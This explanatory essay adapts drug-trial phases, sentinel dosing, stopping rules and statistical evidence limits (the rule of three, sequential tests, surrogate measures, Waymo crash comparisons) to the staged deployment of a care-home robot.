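Before phase 1, FDA has 30 days to review the animal data, manufacturing details and study plan, and it can block the trial if volunteers would face unreasonable risk. By FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25–30% from phase 3. Multiplying these shares suggests 6–7% of the drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three. Robot makers can repair a machine that fails and try again, which chemists can't do with a molecule. A higher pass rate would therefore be reasonable for robots, though a care home would have good reason to distrust gates that every robot passed.

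In phase 1, researchers raise the dose in steps, a process called dose escalation. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, the study plan sets a low starting dose, the largest permitted increase from one group of volunteers to the next, and a maximum exposure. The steps should be smaller if small increases in dose might cause large increases in harm. Nobody in the next group receives the drug until the team has reviewed the previous group's results. The plan can let the team extend a review if the results look unusual, but shortening one requires a formal amendment. A robot maker facing a delivery deadline could use the same rule.

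The plan also contains stopping rules. For healthy volunteers, EMA expects dosing to stop after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, or after severe but non-serious reactions in two people in the same group. The team must specify for each rule whether the stop is temporary or final. It may not repeat a dose that triggered a stopping rule, though it may try a lower one.

Setting these rules in advance also protects the evidence. Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*, criticised researchers for stopping an Alzheimer's prevention trial early, without following rigorous procedures, amid alarm about the heart risks of similar drugs. Nobody could reliably interpret the resulting data.

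Later trials usually have a control group, whose members receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Without one, researchers can't tell which bad events would have happened anyway. This matters in a care home, where residents often fall. Suppose the dining room had six falls in the month before the robot arrived and eight in the month after. The robot might have caused two falls, or none. The home could learn more by using the robot at randomly chosen lunches, having staff carry the trays at the others, and comparing the number of falls.

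Many large trials also have an independent monitoring board. Its members can see during the trial which patients received the drug and how they are doing, and can recommend stopping the trial. The robot's board might include a geriatrician and a safety engineer, neither paid by the supplier.

### Six men and a ten-minute gap

On 13 March 2006, a company running a trial in London gave TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates the immune system, to human volunteers for the first time. Earlier laboratory and animal work had shown no detectable toxic effects. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who were among the hospital doctors who later treated the men, report the outcome in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006).

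Eight healthy men took part. Six received the drug and two received a placebo, and staff started the infusions ten minutes apart. All six men given the drug developed a severe inflammatory reaction within about 90 minutes of their infusions, and within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All six survived, though one spent 21 days in intensive care.

Staff started the infusions ten minutes apart, but the earliest headache came 50 minutes after an infusion, so at least five men had begun receiving the drug before anyone showed symptoms. Waiting two hours after the first man's infusion would have revealed the reaction and spared the other five. Monitoring was also too slow. Blood samples taken eight hours after the infusions went to an outside laboratory, as planned, so the results weren't available while the men were getting worse. A robot's supplier would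 make the same mistake if it examined the day's near misses only after an overnight upload.

CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that a British expert group recommended giving the first dose to only one person in trials of this type, then waiting long enough for reactions to appear before dosing anyone else. The EMA now expects this "sentinel" approach for every group of volunteers, unless researchers have a clear scientific reason to depart from it.

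A care home can introduce its robot to one resident first, but it has to choose carefully how long to wait before introducing it to the rest. A collision is obvious immediately, but it might take three weeks for a resident to trust the robot enough to lean on it, or for staff to become bored with watching it.

### Harm that took five years to confirm

Vioxx, a painkiller from the American company Merck, went on sale in 1999 after passing its trials. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In VIGOR, a trial published in 2000, patients taking Vioxx had already had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen, an older painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. Merck ended sales after the risk appeared in a placebo-controlled trial of whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps, and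 the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping the trial.

*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rofecoxib could have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. The figure comes from applying the polyp trial's excess of 16 events per 1,000 patients to all 80 million users. It is very rough, because many users took the drug for less time than the trial's patients.

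The same study tested whether British family doctors' records could have revealed the problem sooner, and two methods found a signal well before the withdrawal. One compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's earlier use, and did so within two years of launch. The other compared current users with similar past users and took three years. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, which makes detection look easier than it would have been at the time. The first method can also exaggerate the risk of a new drug whose use is growing, because patients are then more likely to be taking it in recent months than in earlier ones.

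Only people who had taken Vioxx continuously for more than three months had a clearly higher risk, so a short trial could have missed it. Voluntary reports from doctors and patients were also of little help, because they miss an estimated 90% or more of serious drug reactions. They are especially poor at detecting an increase in common events, such as heart attacks in older patients, because a case caused by a drug looks like any other.

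A fall caused by a care-home robot can look like an ordinary fall. If a resident falls ten minutes after the robot has moved her chair, staff probably won't connect the two. The home should therefore record where the robot was and what it had been doing before every fall, and compare falls on days with and without the robot.

### Approval before the evidence is complete

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious illnesses before their makers have proved that patients benefit. Approval can rest on a surrogate measure, such as whether tumours shrink, if the maker runs a confirmatory trial to check whether patients benefit. Patients with few options get promising drugs sooner, but the maker can start selling a drug before finishing that trial.

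*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers 278 approvals up to the end of 2021. In May 2022, 104 of them still had unfinished trials. Of these, 35 had a trial past its original completion date, four by more than five years. Medicare and Medicaid, two public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with late trials from 2018 to 2021. HCPLive reports a study that counted individual trials. Of 100 that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late, though half of those had since finished, typically about a year after the deadline.

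A late trial is a reason to worry about the drug. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won regular approval. Drugs with low benefit or safety concerns at the start tended to take longer to win it, and the most beneficial drugs tended to win it first.

Congress responded in 2022 by letting FDA require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves the drug, and set enrolment targets and deadlines, according to FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025). FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* lists approval's effect on enrolment among the factors FDA plans to consider when deciding whether a trial is underway. Patients have less reason to join a trial and risk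 getting the placebo once they can get the drug from a doctor.

A care home could run into the same problem if it admits the robot to the dining room on good early results and promises to compare falls later. The comparison may never happen, because by then the manager may have cut a lunchtime shift and nobody will want to remove the robot every other day to make the comparison. The home should start the comparison before it changes the rota.

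### What a dose means for a robot

A robot has no dose in milligrams. The nearest equivalent combines what the robot may do, how long it works and how close it is to people:

dose = authority × exposure × closeness

This rough illustration for the 90 kg care-home robot uses the robot's kinetic energy as a proxy for authority and the average number of people within 1.5 m as a proxy for closeness.

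| Setting | Energy | Hours | People nearby | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry at 0.3 m/s | 4 J | 100 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Dining room at 0.3 m/s | 4 J | 20 | 6 | 480 |
| Dining room at 0.6 m/s | 16 J | 20 | 6 | 1,920 |

Twenty hours in the dining room give 12 times the dose of 100 hours in the laundry. Doubling the speed quadruples the dose, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. If the supplier made both changes at once, the dose would be 48 times as high, and nobody would know which change had caused any new problem.

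This index is too crude to serve as a safety threshold. It leaves out the temperature of the tea, and permission to hand out tablets would greatly increase the robot's authority without adding any energy. The index is more useful for spotting a step that is too large.

Drug trials also increase the dose and the number of people who receive it at different stages. In phase 1, researchers raise the dose while the groups are small. By phase 3, they have mostly settled on a dose and give it to many more people. A robot's deployment can follow the same order, increasing the robot's authority while few people are nearby and then holding it steady as more residents and homes join.

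### Five stages for the care-home robot

The plan below applies these ideas to the robot's work carrying trays. The numbers are invented, and a real home would need medical and engineering advice to set its own.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Limits | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty ward | Force, stopping and tipping tests; a safety case for this stage | One robot at up to 0.3 m/s; no people on the floor; 100 hours | A failed protective stop |
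| Staff only | 100 hours without a failed stop, including planned network and camera faults | Volunteers from the staff, one for the first shift; lidded cold drinks; 100 hours | Any injury, or two unexpected contacts |
| Residents with an attendant | Staff-stage results; proof that attendants catch planned faults in time | One resident, then four, then twelve; noon to two; 200 hours | Any injury, two near misses, or a planned fault that the attendant misses |
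| Residents with remote supervision | Proof that the robot handles foreseeable faults without the attendant; measured response times for the remote operator | The same room, residents and tasks; one operator per robot; 200 hours | Any injury, or a lost connection that doesn't lead to a safe stop |
| Several homes | Results from the comparison of falls; a check of each new site | Two homes, then four, then eight; no new tasks or higher speeds | An injury in one home pauses that software version in all of them |

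In the staff-only stage, employees fill the role of healthy volunteers. They can learn whether the robot blocks doorways or startles people. But staff are nimbler and sturdier than residents, so a lack of problems with staff justifies only a cautious trial with residents.

The first resident should be someone steady on their feet who understands the trial and wants to take part. The frailest residents should join last. This order makes the early results look better than later ones, so the home shouldn't assume that the injury rate will stay the same as the group grows.

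An injury stops the stage at once. The monitoring board then decides whether the robot can return under conditions the plan already allows. Following EMA's rule on repeated doses, the robot shouldn't return with the same speed, tasks and number of residents. It could go back to working with one resident or to carrying only cold food.

The limits on hours restrict how much damage an unsafe robot can do before the next review. Proving that the robot is safe may take more than 200 hours, and how many it takes is a statistical question.

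### What supervised driving failed to test in Tempe

The third stage can be dangerous even with an attendant. On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving car with an attendant aboard when it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

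The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her previous movements, so it couldn't predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. It was designed not to brake hard if that would only make an unavoidable crash less severe.

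The operator was watching a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked back at the road about one second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

Uber had already removed other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking during automated driving to avoid conflicts between the two systems. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet had made note-taking easier, and the change let Uber put more cars on the road. In staged-gate terms, the change increased exposure and weakened the human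 fallback at the same time, though Uber treated it as an operational decision.

Uber's safety record gave little warning. Its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times in automated mode. Across its five test locations, Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

Long supervised experience can even make supervision worse. As the NTSB explains, people are poor at monitoring automation, and they are less likely to notice a failure when failures are rare. The following calculation shows why this matters:

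harmful failures = robot's failures × share the attendant misses

Suppose an early version of the care-home robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 trays and the attendant misses one mistake in ten. Residents then face one harmful failure in 10,000 trays. A better version makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 trays, but the attendant has become bored and misses half of these mistakes. The rate is now one in 20,000, so a tenfold improvement in the robot has made residents only twice as safe. If the home removes the attendant because the record looks good, the rate returns to one in 10,000.

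A clean record under supervision can also mean that the attendants never had to intervene, so the home has to test whether they work as a fallback. An engineer could occasionally make the robot drift towards an empty chair and measure how long the attendant takes to stop it. Attendants who know about the tests will probably pay more attention, so the tests should continue for as long as the home relies on attendants.

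A home testing a robot also has to act on the problems it finds. Uber's test cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. In the 11 months to February 2018, those reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others, but kept relying on one operator per car. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of a fatal crash in March 2018, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight among the contributing factors. When testing resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators and a system that alerted them and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

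Some schemes relax supervision after a set amount of work, as California does with mileage thresholds for driverless cars. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a plan in which a physician approves an AI system's first 100 acne prescriptions, reviews the next 400 after the fact, and then checks a weekly sample. Counts are easy to verify, but they show only how often a reviewer saw no reason to object. Testing whether reviewers would catch errors requires inserting a few on purpose.

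### Stages for surgery and health-care AI

Surgeons had to adapt the drug-trial model before roboticists did. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* gives several reasons why the model suits surgery badly. An operation's result depends on the surgeon's skill, engineers keep modifying the equipment, and surgeons or patients may prefer one treatment too strongly to accept random assignment.

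The alternative is IDEAL, which stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery* describes this framework, first published in 2009. Surgeons try an idea on fewer than ten carefully chosen patients, then develop it with a few more. During exploration, teams learn how to use it in wider practice. They assess it formally only after that, and long-term surveillance follows. Teams can therefore change a technique before the large trial, while few patients depend on it.

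In 2024, an expert group led by Hani Marcus published a version of IDEAL for surgical robots in *Nature Medicine*. Guzman and colleagues report that, for robots that include AI, the group recommends examining the AI separately, testing it in simulation, and then starting with the first patients. Studies at several sites then help experts agree on which patients and procedures a full trial should include. The framework also calls for developers to document changes to the device openly, according to *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*.

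Some researchers doubt that IDEAL will suit future robots. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* acknowledges this doubt but calls IDEAL probably the best framework available. It also suggests that a robot may need a separate IDEAL stage for each type of operation, much as the T-levels apply to one task at a time.

*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson et al., 2020) proposed testing health-care software in phases modelled on drug and device trials, arguing that computer tests alone weren't enough because results depend on users and their surroundings. *Clinical trials informed framework for real world clinical implementation and deployment of artificial intelligence applications* (You et al., 2025) proposed four phases. The first checks safety without letting the system influence care. The second tests whether the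 system works under favourable conditions, and the third tests whether it improves on existing care in ordinary use. The fourth is continued monitoring.

Developers often begin with a silent trial, in which the software analyses live cases but nobody acts on its output. The care-home robot could likewise stand in a corner of the dining room with its motors off while engineers recorded the movements its model would have chosen. With almost no danger to anyone, this might reveal that the robot mistakes a walking frame for a chair. The trial couldn't show how residents would react to a moving robot, or what the robot would do after its first movement had changed the scene.

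### Where robots differ from drugs

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but the robot's software changes every month. The third stage's 200 hours, at two hours a day, take 100 days, which is long enough for three updates. The supplier could keep one version in the dining room for the whole stage and test newer ones in the empty ward. But urgent security fixes make a complete freeze unrealistic, so the plan should specify which changes would restart the 200-hour count.

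Consent is a harder problem. The TGN1412 volunteers had agreed to take part in a drug trial, though the danger was much greater than they could have expected, whereas the woman in Tempe hadn't agreed to take part in any test. In a care home, one resident may welcome the robot while the person at the next table is afraid of it. Visitors may meet it without warning, and residents with dementia may be unable to give informed consent.

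People share roads with learner drivers without signing a consent form, but learners need a licence and must follow public rules, and one learner's bad habit doesn't spread to thousands of cars overnight. Medical research offers a better model. American rules allow some emergency trials without each patient's consent, under strict conditions that include consulting the community and announcing the trial in advance. For the robot, the home could ask residents or their representatives, keep a robot-free dining area with the same food and service, and have an independent ethics committee review the plan. Strangers on a public road can't avoid a driverless car as easily, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence before it reaches them.

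Sites can also differ more than doses do. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an eye-screening system that had matched specialists on existing images but failed in Thai clinics, where poor lighting and slow internet led it to reject images or time out. Two hundred more hours in the original clinic wouldn't have revealed the problem. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL to medical AI, therefore argues against tying a stage to a fixed number of patients. Assessors should also consider the risk, the variety of sites and whether anyone has used the system in live care. The care-home robot's fifth stage should include homes with different floors, lighting and staffing, and each home should begin with a short staff-only trial.

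Finally, a software fault can affect a whole fleet at once. A dangerous drug can also harm many people, but they usually start taking it at different times. Suppose an update makes the robot scald someone once in every 1,000 hours, and robots in 100 homes each work ten hours a day. Releasing it everywhere at once would cause about one scald a day. The supplier could instead send it to one home for two weeks, much as researchers give a first dose to one volunteer. In those 140 hours, the chance of at least one scald would be only about 13%:

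1 − e^(−140/1,000) ≈ 0.13

Testing in a single first home would therefore catch a fault that appears every few hours but would usually miss this one. The supplier has to keep widening the release in steps and pool reports from every home. Unlike a doctor whose patient has already swallowed a tablet, the supplier can withdraw a bad version from every home within minutes, though the withdrawal command has to let each robot put down its tray first.

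## How much testing each stage needs

In the plan for the care-home robot, the third stage ends after 200 hours among residents. A robot that injured someone every 67 hours on average, or about once a month at two hours a day, would still have a 5% chance of finishing the stage without injuring anyone. The manager therefore can't conclude that the robot is safe just because nobody was hurt during the stage.

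### The rule of three

Suppose a robot injures people at an average rate of λ per hour, and every hour carries the same risk regardless of what happened before. Its chance of working n hours without an injury is:

P(no injuries) = e^(−λn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a robot hurts no one in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its injury rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A robot with a higher rate would hurt someone in at least 95% of test runs of that length. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the robot is safe, because the calculation leaves out everything else that people know about it.

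| Hours without an injury | Upper limit on the injury rate | In a home that uses the robot two hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 per 67 hours | One a month |
| 3,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | One every 16 months |
| 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 hours | One every 14 years |

If the robot causes one injury, the 3 becomes 4.7. It becomes 6.3 after two injuries and 7.8 after three. One injury in 3,000 hours therefore gives an upper limit of about one injury per 630 hours.

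The same arithmetic applies to cars. California requires 50,000 test miles in each testing phase for passenger cars, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Completing them without an injury crash rules out only injury-crash rates above about one per 16,700 miles. Human drivers average far fewer, about one per 1.1 million miles. That figure divides the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drove in 2024 by the 3.07 million drivers the US National Safety Council (NSC) lists in injury crashes that year. The mileage is estimated from the deaths and death rate in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. An average driver would therefore complete 50,000 miles without an injury crash about 95% of the time, but a driver with ten times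 the crash rate would still do so 63% of the time.

Deaths are much rarer, at 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). A fleet would have to drive 273 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, made this problem widely known. Kalra and Paddock used a rate of 1.09 and arrived at 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. They concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before release, at least for injuries and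 deaths.

### What a clean record leaves open when the fleet grows

A supplier usually wants to follow a good trial with a much larger release. If the next stage has g times as much exposure as all the testing so far, the upper limit on the expected number of injuries is:

(3/n) × (g × n) = 3g

The following calculation is invented for illustration. Suppose eight homes have used the robot for a combined 3,000 hours without an injury. The supplier now wants to put it in about 400 homes for a year, adding 300,000 hours. Since g is 100, the clean record can't rule out a rate that would injure 300 people over that year. This assumes that the software stays the same, the new homes are as risky as the old ones, injuries occur independently, staff report all of them, and nobody withdraws the robot after the first few.

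The figure of 300 is an upper limit, not a forecast, but a robot with a much lower injury rate could still cause serious harm. A robot that injured someone every 10,000 hours on average would have a 74% chance of completing the 3,000-hour trial without injuring anyone, and would then injure about 30 people in the larger release.

A supplier can do something about the last assumption. At the limit of one injury per 1,000 hours, 400 homes using the robot for two hours a day would have their first injury within a day or two on average. If the supplier paused the whole fleet at once, the harm would usually stop at one person. If it took a week to hear about the injury and act on it, the expected total would be:

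1 + (800 hours a day × 7 days × 0.001) = 6.6 injuries

Quick reporting and a fleet-wide pause therefore protect residents more than another few hundred hours of incident-free testing would. They don't help as much with injuries nobody links to the robot, such as falls that look like ordinary ones.

The home could also decide how many injuries it would accept and calculate how much exposure to allow. To keep the upper limit at one expected injury, the next stage could have only 1,000 hours of exposure, a third as much as the testing so far. No company could build a business at that pace, so the company has to justify growth with both its clean record and other evidence, such as force limits that hold whatever the model does.

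### Twenty successes out of twenty

Success rates involve the same problem. If a robot delivers 20 trays out of 20, the lowest success rate p that is reasonably compatible with this result is:

p^20 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.86

A robot that drops one tray in eight has about a 7% chance of carrying 20 trays in a row without dropping one. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 99%, a robot would need 299 successes in a row. For 99.9%, it would need 2,995.

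Gates often set a required score but not a number of trials. Eide and Holt's proposed gate, for example, requires a robot to score at least 98% on its emergency routine. A robot that succeeded in 49 of 50 trials would pass, but its true success rate could be as low as 91%. A better rule would require the lower confidence limit to reach 98%, which takes 149 trials without a failure. Running that many trials is expensive, so testers have good reason to look for ways to finish sooner.

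### Stopping early without cheating

Checking the results as they come in and stopping once they look convincing can save time, but it inflates the error rate of an ordinary statistical test, because each look is another chance for luck to produce a convincing result. If someone checks ten times at equal intervals, a test designed to give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 19% of the time. The error rate also rises if a supplier runs 50 trials, narrowly misses the threshold, and adds 20 more.

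Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks of the results. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP for comparing two robot policies. Before testing, the evaluator chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 5%, and the maximum number of trials to run. After each pair of trials, they count each policy's successes and look up whether to stop and declare a winner or continue.

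A computer works out these stopping points in advance. It spreads the permitted 5% chance of error evenly over all the possible looks, so with a maximum of 500 trials each look adds 0.01 percentage points. At each look, it calculates how likely every possible pair of success counts would be if the policies were equally good. It then marks the least likely pairs as stopping points until it has used up the error allowed so far, which keeps the total chance of error within 5% however often the evaluator looks.

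How many trials STEP avoids depends on how different the policies are. In one experiment, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP would have picked the better one after 19 trials of each. In a harder comparison across three simulated tasks, it needed 392 trials per policy, while two existing sequential methods needed 554 and 578. Snyder and colleagues report that, across all their tests, STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing methods.

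Snyder and colleagues also compared two well-known models, Octo and OpenVLA, which put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each. Neither STEP nor the other sequential methods could tell whether OpenVLA was really better, and the researchers estimate that settling the question would require allowing up to about 500 trials per model. Robotics researchers typically run 10 to 60. If the care-home robot's monthly update lowered its success rate by eight percentage points, a test of that size would probably miss the change.

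STEP compares two policies, but a gate usually has to decide whether one policy is good enough. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, can do this. Suppose the home wants to accept a robot that spills 1% of its trays and reject one that spills 3%, with about a 5% chance of either mistake. After each tray, the tester divides the probability of the results so far at a 1% spill rate by their probability at a 3% rate. The robot passes if this ratio rises to 19 and fails if it falls to 1/19.

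The robot passes after 145 trays without a spill. Each spill adds about 54 clean trays to the requirement, and the robot fails immediately if it has three spills in the first 20 trays. A kitchen assistant could apply the rule with a tally sheet. The rule would work badly for broken hips, because no home should wait for enough of them to support a statistical decision.

### Near misses and other surrogate measures

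Surrogate measures let assessors learn from events that are more common and less harmful than injuries. California's new rules require driverless-car companies to report hard braking, system failures and vehicles that get stuck. The care home might count its robot's near misses, sudden stops, or the times an attendant has to take over.

Suppose the robot has 50 near misses and no injuries in 3,000 hours. If one near miss in 100 leads to an injury, the home can estimate one injury per 6,000 hours, which is more useful than the upper limit of one per 1,000. But the estimate depends on the one-in-100 ratio, which may change when someone modifies the robot.

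Doctors learned this from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s. Heart attack patients with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. The trial randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the treatment had worked for all of them by the surrogate measure.

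The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The extra beats helped predict which untreated patients would die, but suppressing them with these drugs didn't prevent deaths. The drugs could themselves cause fatal rhythm problems, and counting extra beats didn't reveal that risk.

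A robot's developer could also mistake fewer sudden stops for better safety. Robots that stop suddenly more often may also have more collisions, because poor perception can cause both. But the developer could reduce stops by making the robot slower to react. A delay like the one in Uber's test car would tend to improve a hard-braking score while making the car more dangerous. Takeovers by a human attendant are also ambiguous, because their number can fall either when the robot improves or when the attendant stops paying attention.

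To validate a surrogate such as near misses, researchers need to compare several changes to the robot, such as software versions or new speed limits, and count surrogate events and injuries for each. If changes that halve near misses consistently reduce injuries by a similar amount, near misses are a reasonable guide to the effect of the next change of the same kind. It isn't enough for near misses and injuries to occur in the same places. Researchers also need a plausible mechanism connecting the two. For example, a measured blow just below the injury limit is closer to an injury than a sudden stop in an empty corridor.

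This kind of validation requires many injuries, so a care home can't do it alone. Until someone has done it, the home can reasonably treat a rise in a surrogate, such as near misses, as a reason to hold the robot at its current stage, because a false alarm causes only a delay. But it shouldn't promote the robot just because near misses have fallen.

### What 271 million miles can establish

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, now has enough exposure to compare injuries directly. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026:

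| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes. Human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Even allowing for luck, the upper limit for three events is 7.8, still far below 58. The count may be slightly low because Waymo leaves a crash's status as unknown if it can't get the police report in time.

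The main difficulty is making the human crash rate comparable to Waymo's. Waymo calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the human crash rates in the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Comparing Waymo's rate per vehicle with a human rate per crash would therefore make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

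Human drivers also leave about 32% of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to compensate. That correction is uncertain, but without it the benchmark would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's injury rate would still be 74% lower.

A common criticism is that Waymo supplies the data and employs many of the researchers, as Gizmodo notes. A source in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but pointed out that anyone could use the data. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, have since published an outside analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's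 driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'.

The independent result supports Waymo's main claim, but the two sources differ on San Francisco. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of only 35% there, whereas Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and they use different benchmarks. The IIHS researchers used the whole urban area without giving extra weight to the busy districts where Waymo drives. Waymo's injury rates are similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but its human benchmarks for the two cities are 6.71 and 1.95. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on which human drivers the cars are compared with.

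That choice has been contentious in New York. A report by the group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes than the city's taxis and other for-hire cars, but Miller rejects that conclusion in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*. City Journal found Waymo, all city drivers and for-hire drivers essentially equal on fatal crashes, but noted that the data were too sparse to conclude much.

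Fatality data are sparse everywhere. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so luck could easily explain a count of one or two. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety researcher, says in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that Waymo would need about a billion miles to settle the question. That seems about right, because human drivers would have 11 deaths in that distance, and luck alone would be unlikely to produce five or fewer. Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles to report on fatalities separately.

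Koopman also points out that most of the miles come from places with good driving conditions. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow. Gizmodo adds that Waymo did little freeway driving before November 2025, while people do about a quarter of their driving on highways and freeways. The human benchmark excludes freeways too, so this gap doesn't make the comparison unfair, but the results don't measure freeway safety. The evidence is strong for the streets and weather that Waymo's cars have already driven in, and a new operating domain needs its own evidence.

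Waymo is the only company that publishes enough mileage for outsiders to calculate comparable crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which needs no mileage but can't show whether a company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do. The IIHS researchers read every report, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. A care home could avoid both problems by requiring robot suppliers to report hours of use along with injuries.

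### When the hours are not alike

The formulas above assume that every hour is an independent, identical trial, and monthly updates are the first thing to break that assumption. If the care-home robot's 3,000 clean hours cover six software versions, the current version may have run for only 500 of them. Those 500 hours alone are consistent with a rate as high as one injury per 167 hours, which raises the upper limit for the 300,000-hour release from 300 injuries to 1,800.

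Even Waymo has too little data to assess each software release separately, so it combines results from all of them. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over ten million miles, Waymo would expect about 13 injury crashes instead of seven. An alarm set at 12 crashes, to keep false alarms below 5%, would miss the doubling about three times in ten. The combined record is good evidence about Waymo's cars on average, but it can't replace tests of each release.

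Trials at one site also resemble each other. Figure's 420 household trials took place in only 30 homes, or 14 per home, and a robot that struggles with one bedroom's lighting will probably struggle there every time. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, where m is the number of trials per site and ρ measures how similar the results within a site are:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

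If ρ were 0.2, which is only a guess, the design effect would be 3.6, and the 420 trials would give about as much information as 117 independent ones. The margin of error on Figure's 56% success rate would grow from about 5 percentage points to 9. Testing in more homes would reduce this uncertainty much faster than running more trials in the same homes.

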